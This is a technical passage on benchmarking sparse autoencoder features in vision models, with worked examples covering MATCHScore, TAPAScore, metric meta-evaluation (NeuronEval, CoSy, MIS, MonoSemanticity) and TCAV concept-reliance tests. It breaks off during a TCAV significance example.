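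Limiting coalitions to three features is usually enough, since scores level off beyond that. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20, half of CUB's 312 attributes used five or fewer. Simply combining the features with the best individual scores works much worse. With ten features per concept, a Matryoshka SAE with a dictionary of 256 scored 0.08 this way on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, compared with 0.34 for FBMP. (Both figures include the correction described next.)

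The scoring deliberately ignores the size of activations. A feature that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs counts as active on both, and the resulting false positives lower its score for either concept. Klotz and colleagues regard this as a fair penalty for mixing concepts. They also tried a version of matching pursuit that uses activation sizes. It was competitive on COCO with small and moderate dictionaries, but scored close to zero on CUB after correction.

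### Correcting for chance matches

The MATCHScore of a whole SAE is the average F1 over all $A$ concepts:

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a, \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z_l\Big).$$

Here $y_a$ contains the labels for concept $a$, $S_a$ is its coalition, $z_l$ records whether feature $l$ is active on each image, and $\bigvee$ means OR.

This average favours large dictionaries. Suppose a concept appears in 5 of 20 images, and each feature is active on 5 images at random. The chance that a given feature has an F1 of 0.8 or more is 0.5%. The chance that at least one does is 47% with 128 features and practically 100% with 4,096. Real datasets have far more images, so scores this high are much rarer by chance, but Klotz and colleagues still found that the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily between these two sizes. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE put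 through the same matching procedure, and call the result ΔMATCHScore.

An untrained SAE's features are random directions in the activation space of a trained network, and even a random direction separates some kinds of photograph from others. The correction removes this separation as well as the chance matches found in the search for coalitions, so ΔMATCHScore measures what SAE training adds to random directions. Scoring the coalitions on held-out images would remove only the chance matches.

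### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A high ΔMATCHScore shows only a correlation. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a feature matched one-to-one with "sports ball" on COCO. Its four most activating images all show tennis scenes, but one contains no visible ball, so the feature may respond to tennis in general. Removing the ball from a photograph while leaving the player and court in place would test this.

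They built two sets of image pairs for this purpose. The first, synCUB, uses the 33 bird species and 45 candidate attributes that *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) had selected to test concept bottleneck models. The image generator FLUX.2 receives a photograph to edit and another that shows the desired attribute. It then changes, for example, a solid breast pattern to a spotted one while keeping the same bird, pose and background. For the second set, synCOCO, the editor only removes objects, because adding them would often produce implausible scenes. It removes every instance of the object category with the fewest instances in the photograph.

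A classifier then checked whether each edit had worked, and people reviewed the pairs it flagged. For synCUB, this reduced 3,063 pairs to 2,933. Removing objects for synCOCO was less reliable. Reviewers rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object remained, so Klotz and colleagues kept only pairs that a person had approved. This left 2,534 of the original 9,000.

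The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features respond to these edits. For each pair, the evaluator checks the coalition for the added concept before and after the edit. The result $\delta_{\text{add}}$ is 1 if the coalition switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The evaluator calculates $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ in the same way for the removed concept. With $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ as the averages over all pairs,

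$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose there are ten pairs. The added concept's features switch on in six and off in one, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = (6-1)/10 = 0.5$. The removed concept's features switch off in four and never switch on, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.4$. The TAPAScore is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added and $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero, so the two datasets' scores are not directly comparable. The averages for additions and removals are worth reporting separately, because an SAE that responds to 90% of additions and no removals would also score 0.9.

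The score only counts features that switch between active and inactive, so it does not change if a feature's activation falls from 5.0 to 0.1. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also switch off without its own input changing, because the edit has strengthened another feature that takes its place among the $K$ largest. Inspecting the activations before the TopK step would distinguish this from a real response to the edit.

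TAPAScore also excludes features that the edit should have left alone. Klotz and colleagues measure these separately by calculating how often the coalition for an untouched attribute switches on or off, which happened in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider these rates low, and random switching can't explain a high TAPAScore because switches in opposite directions cancel out. But 21% is high if the claim is that an edit changes only the features for the edited attribute. Some of the switching may be legitimate, since concepts such as "yellow head" and "yellow crown" can share a "yellow" feature.

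### SAE type and dictionary size

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2 activations, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. BatchTopK resembles TopK but chooses the largest activations across a whole batch of images, so the number of active features can vary from one image to the next. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The table shows how the scores of FBMP coalitions change with dictionary size for CLIP:

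| SAE type | ΔMATCHScore, CUB | TAPAScore, synCUB | ΔMATCHScore, COCO | TAPAScore, synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Rises up to about 1,024, then falls |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows ΔMATCHScore | Rises, then levels off | Rises up to about 1,024, then falls |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows ΔMATCHScore | Rises, then levels off | Peaks at 2,048, but lower overall than the other types |
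| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Rises up to about 2,048, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

The problem is clearest for TopK SAEs on birds, where features match the labels better but respond less to edits as the dictionary grows. Choosing by ΔMATCHScore alone would lead to a dictionary of 2,048 features, well past the size at which TAPAScore begins to fall. Across all SAE types and sizes, though, the two scores correlated positively on birds. On COCO, the correlation was close to zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching, so a better match did not predict a better response to edits.

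One possible explanation is that features in larger dictionaries are more specific. A feature for "spotted breast on a thrush" can help a coalition match the original photographs, but may not switch on when the editor puts the same pattern on a different species. Small datasets could make this worse. CUB's usual training split has 5,994 photographs, or fewer than 1.5 for each feature in a dictionary of 4,096. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction on test images also got worse as the dictionary grew, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because TAPAScore also falls on COCO, which has many more images.

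Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, and using $F_{0.5}$ to choose coalitions of up to three features. For CLIP, whose activation vectors have at least 768 entries, the best BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries for birds were surprisingly small, with fewer features than the activations had dimensions. The advice also depends on the network. With DINOv2, TAPAScore dropped much less, and Matryoshka SAEs had their highest TAPAScores on birds with the largest dictionaries.

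Scores also depend on how many features are active per image. In TopK SAEs with 1,024 features, ΔMATCHScore on birds was highest with 16 or 32 active features and fell sharply above 32. TAPAScore peaked at 16 on synCUB and 32 on synCOCO.

### Errors in the labels and the edits

Both scores depend on the annotations, since wrong labels can lead FBMP to choose the wrong features for the edit test. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 1,000 photographs, and the annotators miss 20 of these and wrongly mark 45 others. Scored against these labels, a feature that detects the concept perfectly has 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 45 false negatives, so its F1 is only 0.71.

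Errors of this kind are common in CUB. Saralajew and colleagues found that its per-image labels agree with the species-level labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, or 84% when they counted only the labels that annotators were most certain of. Some of the disagreements aren't mistakes, because a species-level label may describe legs that a photograph doesn't show, or ignore differences between males and females. But Saralajew and colleagues also found annotators' errors, such as labels for the body and tail of a bird when only its head was visible.

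Klotz and colleagues show how such problems affect individual features. For "orange upperparts", three of the four most activating images showed birds with orange underparts, so the features had captured the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", one of the retrieved birds had visible stripes that the annotator had missed. For "purple underparts", none of the four images were correct, probably because the attribute is so rare in CUB. All three cases lower the match score, although only the second is a labelling error, so a low score is a reason to look at the images before rejecting the features.

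The edited images also contain errors. In a blind check of synCUB, reviewers rejected 10.7% of the pairs the classifier had not flagged and 20.7% of the pairs it had flagged. Klotz and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the unflagged pairs may be faulty. The flagged pairs may be worse, because the original review had removed only 130 of roughly 1,650 (8%). If 10% of all pairs are faulty and the features don't respond to them, even a perfect SAE can score only 1.8 out of 2.

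A feature might also respond to traces left by the editor instead of the new attribute. To test for this, one could run photographs through the editor without changing any attribute and count how often the coalitions switch. Klotz and colleagues compare the SAE features with a linear classifier trained on the original activations for each concept. If neither responds to an edit, the fault probably lies in the edited image or the network's representation of it. If only the classifier responds, the SAE has failed to isolate information that was available. On birds, every SAE had a much lower match score than these classifiers.

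### A benchmark with known objects

Building images from known objects avoids annotation errors altogether. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, made 12 datasets of collages, each collage showing four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They trained SAEs with exactly one feature per object. The score for object $j$ is the accuracy of the best single feature at the best threshold:

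$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{i,\lambda} P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big).$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\lambda$ is the threshold, and $y_j$ indicates whether the object is present. Standard SAEs averaged 0.80 to 0.83 across four vision networks. Archetypal SAEs, which require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, reached 0.95 to 0.96.

The gap is larger than it looks because accuracy counts a feature as correct whenever it is inactive and its object is absent. With 20 objects, an average collage is missing 16, so features that are never active would have an accuracy of 0.80. With nine objects, they would score 0.56. The standard SAEs may therefore have isolated few of the objects in the larger sets. F1 would show this, since a feature that is never active has an F1 of zero.

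Fel and colleagues also trained SAEs several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions from different runs and measured their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the dictionaries are identical. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.54, while a slightly relaxed version of the archetypal SAE scored 0.93. A match score from one training run may thus describe features that another run wouldn't reproduce. Comparisons of SAE types or dictionary sizes should therefore report how much the scores vary across several training runs of each version.

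## Checking whether a metric can be trusted

A metric can give the same score on every training run and still score wrong explanations highly. Researchers therefore test the metrics, a practice called meta-evaluation. They check whether a metric gives correct concept names higher scores than wrong ones, whether its score falls when they corrupt the concept labels, whether it gives lower scores to untrained models and random numbers, and whether its scores match human judgments. Several metrics pass one of these tests and fail another.

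### Units with known names

An ImageNet classifier has one output unit for each class, and training pushes the "coffee mug" unit to respond to coffee mugs. An evaluator therefore knows the unit's correct name and can check whether the metric gives that name a high score.

Kopf and colleagues did this for CoSy, which compares a unit's activations on images generated from its name with its activations on control photographs. They scored 50 output units from each of four ImageNet networks, using both the unit's true class name and a randomly chosen one. The table gives the averages.

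| Network | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | MAD, true name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The gap is wide for every network, and it stayed about the same when Kopf and colleagues removed photographs of the true class from the controls. The AUC of individual random names varied a lot, though, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. An AUC of 0.70 is only about one standard deviation above the average for random names, so it is weak evidence that a particular name is right.

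The test is also easy, because a random class usually has nothing to do with the unit. Naming methods tend to confuse related concepts, such as "coffee mug" with "cup" or "espresso", which are much harder to tell apart than "coffee mug" and "submarine".

Oikarinen and colleagues set a harder test for the metrics in NeuronEval. They use each metric to score every unit with every candidate name, then rank all the pairs in one list. With 1,000 units and 1,000 names, only 1,000 of the million pairs are correct, and a good metric puts those at the top. They summarize the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which they call meta-AUPRC. It is 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect one and close to 0 if the order is random. For example, two units and three names make six pairs, two of them correct. If the correct pairs come first and third, the meta-AUPRC is the average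 of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83.

Averaged over vision and language models, Pearson correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Recall, defined here as the share of active images that show the concept, scored only 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues think metrics that use the full range of activations have an advantage because reducing activations to yes or no discards information and no single cut-off suits every unit.

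Putting all units in one list also favours metrics whose values are comparable across units. NeuronEval's version of MAD grows with the size of a unit's activations, so a wrong name for a strongly active unit can outrank the right name for a weakly active one. Its meta-AUPRC of 0.70 may therefore understate how well it ranks names for a single unit. CoSy's normalised version should be less affected.

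The ranking of the metrics also changes with the setting. On the concept units of a bottleneck model trained on CUB, inverse AUC scored 0.90, correlation 0.89 and IoU 0.64. This may be because many CUB attributes are fairly common, whereas an ImageNet class covers only one image in a thousand. The next test shows that inverse AUC performs worst on rare concepts.

Most units in known-answer tests come from the output layer or a concept bottleneck, where each unit is trained to match one label. A hidden unit may instead respond strongly to one thing and weakly to several others. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on how these tests rank metrics.

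### Damaged labels

Nobody knows the correct name of a hidden unit, but an evaluator can take the best available name and deliberately make it worse. Oikarinen and colleagues do this in two ways. Their missing-labels test erases each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a name that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. Their extra-labels test marks random images as showing the concept until it has about twice as many labels as before, which imitates a name that is too generic, such as "animal" for a dog unit. If $m$ of $n$ images show the concept, each of the others gains a label with probability

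$$q = \frac{m}{n-m}.$$

A trustworthy metric should fall in both tests.

Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 images, and a unit has an activation of 1 on exactly those images and 0 on the rest. With correct labels, all the metrics below have a perfect value of 1. The table shows their values after 100 false labels are added for the concept, and after 50 of its true labels are removed.

| Metric | Labels doubled to 200 | Labels halved to 50 |
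|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.750 |
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Precision | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.750 | 0.997 |
| MAD | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| AUPRC | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.704 | 0.705 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.707 | 0.707 |

With the labels doubled, half of the images labeled as showing the concept don't activate the unit. Accuracy hardly changes, because it also counts the 9,800 images where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. Label and unit agree on 9,900 of the 10,000 images, so accuracy is 0.99.

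AUC compares each active image with each of the 9,900 inactive ones. The active image has the higher label in 9,800 of these comparisons and ties in the other 100, so AUC is (9,800 + 50)/9,900 = 0.995. IoU leaves out images with neither the concept nor the activation. It divides the 100 images that have both by the 200 that have at least one, so it halves.

The cause is class imbalance, meaning that images without the concept greatly outnumber images with it. If the concept were present in 4,000 of the 10,000 images instead and the labels doubled to 8,000, accuracy would fall to 0.60 and AUC to 0.67, while IoU would again fall to 0.50. In general, for a unit that matches a concept perfectly and a concept present in a fraction $\gamma$ of images, doubling the labels lowers the scores by

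$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = \gamma, \qquad \Delta_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The first two go to zero as the concept gets rarer. This matters especially for SAEs, because training encourages their features to activate rarely.

A drop of 0.01 is also within ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 images and one name fixed in advance, the worst-case margin for accuracy from the first section is 0.014. An evaluator comparing a correct name with one twice as broad as it should be could easily see no difference.

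#### Five of 18 metrics pass

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 metrics. They used real units from eight settings, including hidden layers, output layers, concept bottlenecks and linear probes, as well as simulated units that match their concepts perfectly. The simulated concepts appeared in anywhere from about half of all images to one in 10,000. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and recorded, for each unit, whether the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests, with both real and simulated units.

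Only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed. These are some of the results for real units:

| Metric | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
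| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Accepts names that are too generic |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Accepts names that are too generic |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Accepts names that are too specific |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Accepts names that are too specific |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Accepts names that are too specific |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fails both |

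In the missing-labels test, precision falls for a little under half of the units because erasing labels at random doesn't change precision on average, so it rises about as often as it falls.

Two other metrics were borderline. WPMI, a mutual-information score related to those MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose names, passed with some settings and failed with others. Inverse AUPRC failed only for simulated concepts present in half of all images. This failure would rarely matter for SAE features, but the metric's meta-AUPRC of 0.69 is a separate reason for caution.

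The 0.001 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the choice matters more for accuracy than for most other metrics. An ImageNet class covers 0.1% of images, so doubling its labels lowers accuracy by about 0.001, right at the threshold. For one vision transformer, doubling the labels lowered accuracy enough to meet the threshold for about 63% of output units, and tripling them did so for 99.9%. In the worked example, where the concept covers 1% of images, accuracy and AUC both drop enough to meet the threshold.

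Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter definition, under which a metric passes only if its score falls by at least a fixed amount, however rare the concept is. Accuracy fails whatever amount is chosen, while IoU passes for any amount below one half.

Random labels may also imitate real naming mistakes poorly, because labelling a "dog" unit "animal" adds images of other animals rather than random images. To check, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For the extra-labels test, they replaced each class with the smallest category above it. Correlation fell for 99.6% of units and IoU for 99.8%, but AUC fell for only 52% and recall for none. For the missing-labels test, they built units for broader categories and kept only the labels of the largest subcategory. Correlation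 fell for every unit, inverse AUC for 54% and MAD for 52%. Some figures differed considerably from those with random labels, but the metrics that had passed with random labels passed again.

#### How sampling can spoil a good metric

A metric that passes on the whole dataset can fail on a badly chosen sample. Research on language models often uses top-and-random sampling, in which half the examples are the most activating ones and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 images from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for 99.9% of units on the full dataset but for only 60.3% on this sample. Its meta-AUPRC dropped from 0.88 to 0.66.

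In the worked example, 100 of the 10,000 images carry a false label after doubling, so a random sample of 25 contains at least one of them only about 22% of the time. In the other 78% of samples, the metric cannot detect the false labels. In the simulation, the score similarly fell in 22.6% of trials for a concept present in 1% of images. Evaluators can still oversample active images if they then give those images less weight, as in the importance sampling described earlier.

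A metric must at least pass both label tests. Cosine similarity passes them easily, but the CUB experiment described earlier showed that it stops working when a constant is added to every activation.

### What CoSy's good results leave out

CoSy did very well with known names, but both of its scores, inverse AUC and a version of MAD, fail the missing-labels test.

These scores make sense because CoSy labels every control photograph as lacking the concept, even if the concept appears in it. A metric that reacted strongly to missing labels would therefore penalise correct names. Inverse AUC and MAD hardly react to missing labels, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider desirable with generated images. But for the same reason, they can't penalise a name that covers only part of what activates the unit.

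Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on every picture of a dog and 0 on everything else, and one in ten control photographs shows a dog. The name "dog" gets an AUC of 0.95, counting ties as half, and a MAD of (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3.0. The name "poodle" gets the same scores, because generated pictures of poodles activate the unit just as strongly. If the unit responded slightly more to poodles than to other dogs, "poodle" would have a higher MAD than "dog".

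Comparing true names with random ones is very unlikely to reveal this. A random alternative for a dog unit is more likely to be "submarine" than "poodle", and the units in Kopf and colleagues' test correspond to single ImageNet classes, which are already narrow. Their result is good evidence that CoSy can reject an unrelated name, but not that it can choose between a name that fits and one that is too narrow. The WordNet test suggests that its scores would do little better than chance at that choice.

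This limits how well CoSy can compare naming methods. A method that names only each unit's strongest trigger can score as high as or higher than one that describes everything the unit responds to.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on natural photographs labelled by people or a model, then calculating F1 from the two. In the dog example, both names have a precision of 1. If one in 20 of the active photographs shows a poodle, "poodle" has a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.10, while "dog" scores 1 on both. This requires little extra labelling because recall needs labels only for the active photographs. Alternatively, a vision-language model can label every image, generated or natural, so that no labels are missing and the evaluator can use correlation.

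### Untrained and random controls

A metric meant to show that an SAE has learned interpretable features should score a trained SAE higher than one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues tested this using CLIP activations on CUB and COCO. They compared trained SAEs of every type and size in their study with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations.

The paper that introduced MATCHScore and TAPAScore also tested the MonoSemanticity score (MS) and two metrics from earlier SAE research. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor to relate features to annotated concepts. Centered kernel nearest neighbor alignment (CKNNA) measures whether images that are close together in the network's activations are also close together in the SAE's features. For example, a woodpecker photograph contributes to a high CKNNA if its ten nearest neighbors are the same in both spaces.

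| Metric | Untrained SAE, compared with trained SAEs | Random activations, compared with trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Drops to near zero | Drops to near zero |
| MS | Little difference | Little difference |
| FMS | Little difference on CUB, lower on COCO | Little difference on CUB, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | Higher | Lower |

Klotz and colleagues used MATCHScore without its usual correction here, because ΔMATCHScore subtracts the score of an untrained SAE and would have passed automatically.

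CKNNA's odd result has a plausible explanation. An untrained SAE multiplies the activations by random weights and keeps the largest results, and random projections tend to keep nearby points near each other. Training the SAE to use only a few features can rearrange these neighbourhoods. CKNNA may well measure what it is meant to, but a high value doesn't show whether a person could name the features.

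#### Does SAE training raise the MonoSemanticity score?

The result for MS is consistent with the earlier finding that about 90% of SAE features score higher than raw neurons, because the two comparisons use different baselines. Raw neurons score low partly because they are slightly active on every image, whereas the features of both trained and untrained TopK SAEs are zero on most images. Comparing SAE features with raw neurons therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of being active on few images. Comparing trained SAE features with untrained ones separates the two effects.

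Klotz and colleagues' setup may also have made it hard for MS to show a difference. Most of their SAEs had 32 active features per image and between 128 and 4,096 features in total, so the average feature in the smallest one is active on a quarter of all images. The figure is about 2.6% in the smallest SAE that *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested on CLIP's final layer. A feature active on so many images can hardly have a high MS. Every image in CUB also shows a bird, so any two are fairly similar. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that MS was designed for single features and that averaging it over a whole SAE is their own adaptation.

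A high average MS isn't evidence of successful training by itself, though MS may still distinguish trained from untrained SAEs in some cases. An evaluator should report it next to the score of an untrained SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity. Klotz and colleagues pooled trained SAEs of several types and sizes and compared them with one untrained type, so matched pairs would also make their test more informative. The only metrics that passed on both datasets were the ones they proposed, which is another reason for other groups to repeat the test.

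#### An untrained network is a different control

Klotz and colleagues randomised only the SAE and kept the trained CLIP model. In the training experiment described earlier, Zimmermann and colleagues scored an entirely untrained ResNet-50 with the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). The score rose sharply once training began, so MIS distinguishes this network from its untrained version. But the score was already above the chance level of 0.5 before training, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for an untrained network.

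The control with an untrained SAE is harder to pass, because even random directions in a trained network pick out some similar photographs. A metric that separates trained networks from untrained ones may therefore fail to separate trained SAEs from untrained ones.

### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared MIS with the answers from their earlier human study. Both used the same two-choice task, so the comparison tests how well DreamSim, the image-similarity model inside MIS, can replace a human participant.

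Average machine and human scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 across the nine networks, tested in 14 experimental conditions. The correlation across individual units was lower, at 0.80, partly because the human scores are noisy. If people choose correctly 80% of the time for some unit, the share of correct answers from 30 people has a standard deviation of about 0.07. To estimate the effect of this noise, Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 30 new answers for each unit 1,000 times, using the unit's measured score as the chance of a correct answer. The resulting noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected from any metric, was 0.82. MIS is so close to this ceiling that showing an improvement would require more human answers.

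The correlation for individual units is a more demanding test than the correlation for whole networks. Averaging over each network's units removes most of the noise, and with only 14 points it is hard to tell good metrics apart. The older similarity measures LPIPS and DISTS did about as well as DreamSim for whole networks, but their correlations for individual units were only 0.50 and 0.70.

They also used MIS to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do the two-choice task. People did best on the units with high MIS, worse on randomly chosen units from the earlier study, and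 worst on the units with low MIS. The correlation between machine and human scores on the new units was 0.85.

This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, because nobody could have adjusted MIS to fit answers that didn't exist yet. But leaving out the middle of the range makes a high correlation easier to get, so 0.80 is a better estimate than 0.85 of how MIS performs on an ordinary unit.

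MIS also has the same limitations as the task. The phone-and-ruler unit from earlier would probably get a high score from people too, so agreement with people shows that the machine can replace the participants, but not that the task measures whether a unit has a single meaning.

#### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images, one for each of two units, and asked which set seemed more focused on a single thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, with three answers per question. The majority chose the unit with the higher MS 82.8% of the time.

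How often they agreed depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were. Agreement was 100% for differences between 0.8 and 0.9 but only 56.6% for differences below 0.1. The overall figure assumes that all differences from 0 to 0.9 are equally common. If the questions were spread evenly over nine intervals, each interval had about 111 questions, which is too few to rule out guessing as the explanation for 56.6% agreement.

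Most comparisons in practice involve small differences. In the earlier table for CLIP's final layer, the averages for the two smallest SAEs differ by only 0.07. If two individual features differed by that much, people would barely agree on which was more focused. A difference that small between averages over hundreds of features can still be real, but a person comparing one feature from each SAE might not notice it.

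#### Why a score can match people and fail the untrained control

MS matches human judgments reasonably well, yet its scores barely differ between trained and untrained SAEs. These results are compatible because the human study tests whether MS is higher for the more consistent of two sets of images, while the untrained control tests whether SAE training makes the sets more consistent.

Suppose three features from a trained SAE have an MS of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.75, and three from an untrained SAE have 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70. People might agree with how MS ranks all six. But the averages are 0.42 and 0.40, so MS could rank every feature correctly and its average would still barely distinguish the trained SAE from the untrained one.

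Agreement with people is the relevant test for finding the most consistent features in an SAE. Showing that a new training method produces more interpretable features also requires the untrained control.

### Results by metric

The figures under "Known names" are meta-AUPRC unless marked otherwise. "Not run" means only that none of the five studies used here includes the test, and "not applicable" means that the metric uses no concept labels.

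| Metric | Known names | Damaged labels | Untrained or random controls | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 | Passed | Not run | Not run |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87, but collapses if activations shift by a constant | Passed | Not run | Not run |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | Passed | Not run | Not run |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | Passed | F1 passed as part of MATCHScore | Not run |
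| Precision | 0.80 | Failed: accepts too-specific names | Not run | Not run |
| AUC | 0.77 | Failed: accepts too-generic names | Not run | Not run |
| Inverse AUC | 0.76; in CoSy, 0.98–0.99 for true names and 0.44–0.49 for random ones | Failed: accepts too-specific names | Not run | Not run |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | Failed both tests | Not run | Not run |
| MAD | 0.70; CoSy's version separated true from random names | Failed: accepts too-specific names | Not run | Not run |
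| Recall | 0.67 | Failed: accepts too-generic names | Not run | Not run |
| MATCHScore | Not run | Not run, though F1 passed | Passed | Not run |
| TAPAScore | Not run | Not run | Passed | Not run |
| FMS | Not run | Not run | Failed on CUB, passed on COCO | Not run |
| CKNNA | Not run | Not applicable | Failed: higher for an untrained SAE | Not run |
| MIS | Not run | Not applicable | Partly passed: an untrained network scored lower, but above chance | Passed: 0.80 per unit, with a ceiling of 0.82 |
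| MS | Not run | Not applicable | Failed | Passed for large differences (82.8% overall), weak for small ones (56.6%) |

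## Measuring how much a classifier relies on a concept

A unit can match its concept label perfectly and still have no effect on the classifier's output. To measure reliance, an evaluator has to change the concept and record how the output changes. Some tests shift the activations slightly along the concept direction, while others remove the concept.

### TCAV: a small push along the concept direction

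Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs as part of a reliance test called Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Let $a$ be the activations of layer $l$ for one photograph, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit for class $k$, the class's score before conversion to a probability. If $v$ is a CAV of length 1 and $\epsilon$ is a small number, then

$$h_{l,k}(a + \epsilon v) \approx h_{l,k}(a) + \epsilon\,\nabla h_{l,k}(a)\cdot v.$$

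The logit therefore changes at the rate

$$S = \nabla h_{l,k}(a)\cdot v,$$

which is the directional derivative. A positive $S$ means that slightly more "striped belly" would raise the species' score on that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which $S$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the CAV is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and there are five photographs of one species:

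| Photograph | Gradient of the species logit | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.0) | 1.2 |
| 3 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 1.0) | 0.2 |
| 5 | (0.5, −1.0) | −0.2 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. TCAV uses only the signs, so dividing every gradient by 1,000 would leave the score at 0.8. The score therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that keeps the magnitudes.

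*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one alternative, Concept-Class Match, which averages the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient. The average is 0.45 in this example. It shows how closely the two directions agree, but it also ignores the gradient's length.

The choice of layer affects how much a TCAV score can vary. If only one linear layer separates the activations from the logit, the gradient is the same for every image, so every direction that affects the logit scores either 0 or 1. A score of 1 then shows only that the angle between the CAV and the class's weight vector is less than 90 degrees.

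#### The significance test

Because even random images yield a CAV, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random images as negatives. They then run a two-sided t-test of whether the average score differs from 0.5:

$$t = \frac{\bar q - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average TCAV score, $s$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of runs. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the significance threshold.

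If the positive and negative sets are both random draws of the same size from one pool, the average score over many such draws is 0.5. This is because swapping the two sets reverses the CAV and the sign of every $S$, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3.

The runs are not independent, however, because they all reuse the same concept images. A fixed set of 30 random photographs that happens to show a lot of water will produce CAVs that lean towards water in every run. Such a set can pass the t-test, as this invented example with 20 runs per set shows:

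| Positive images | Average TCAV score | Standard deviation | $t$ against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped bellies | 0.80 | 0.10 | 13.4 |
| Random set A | 0.62 | 0.15 | 3.6 |
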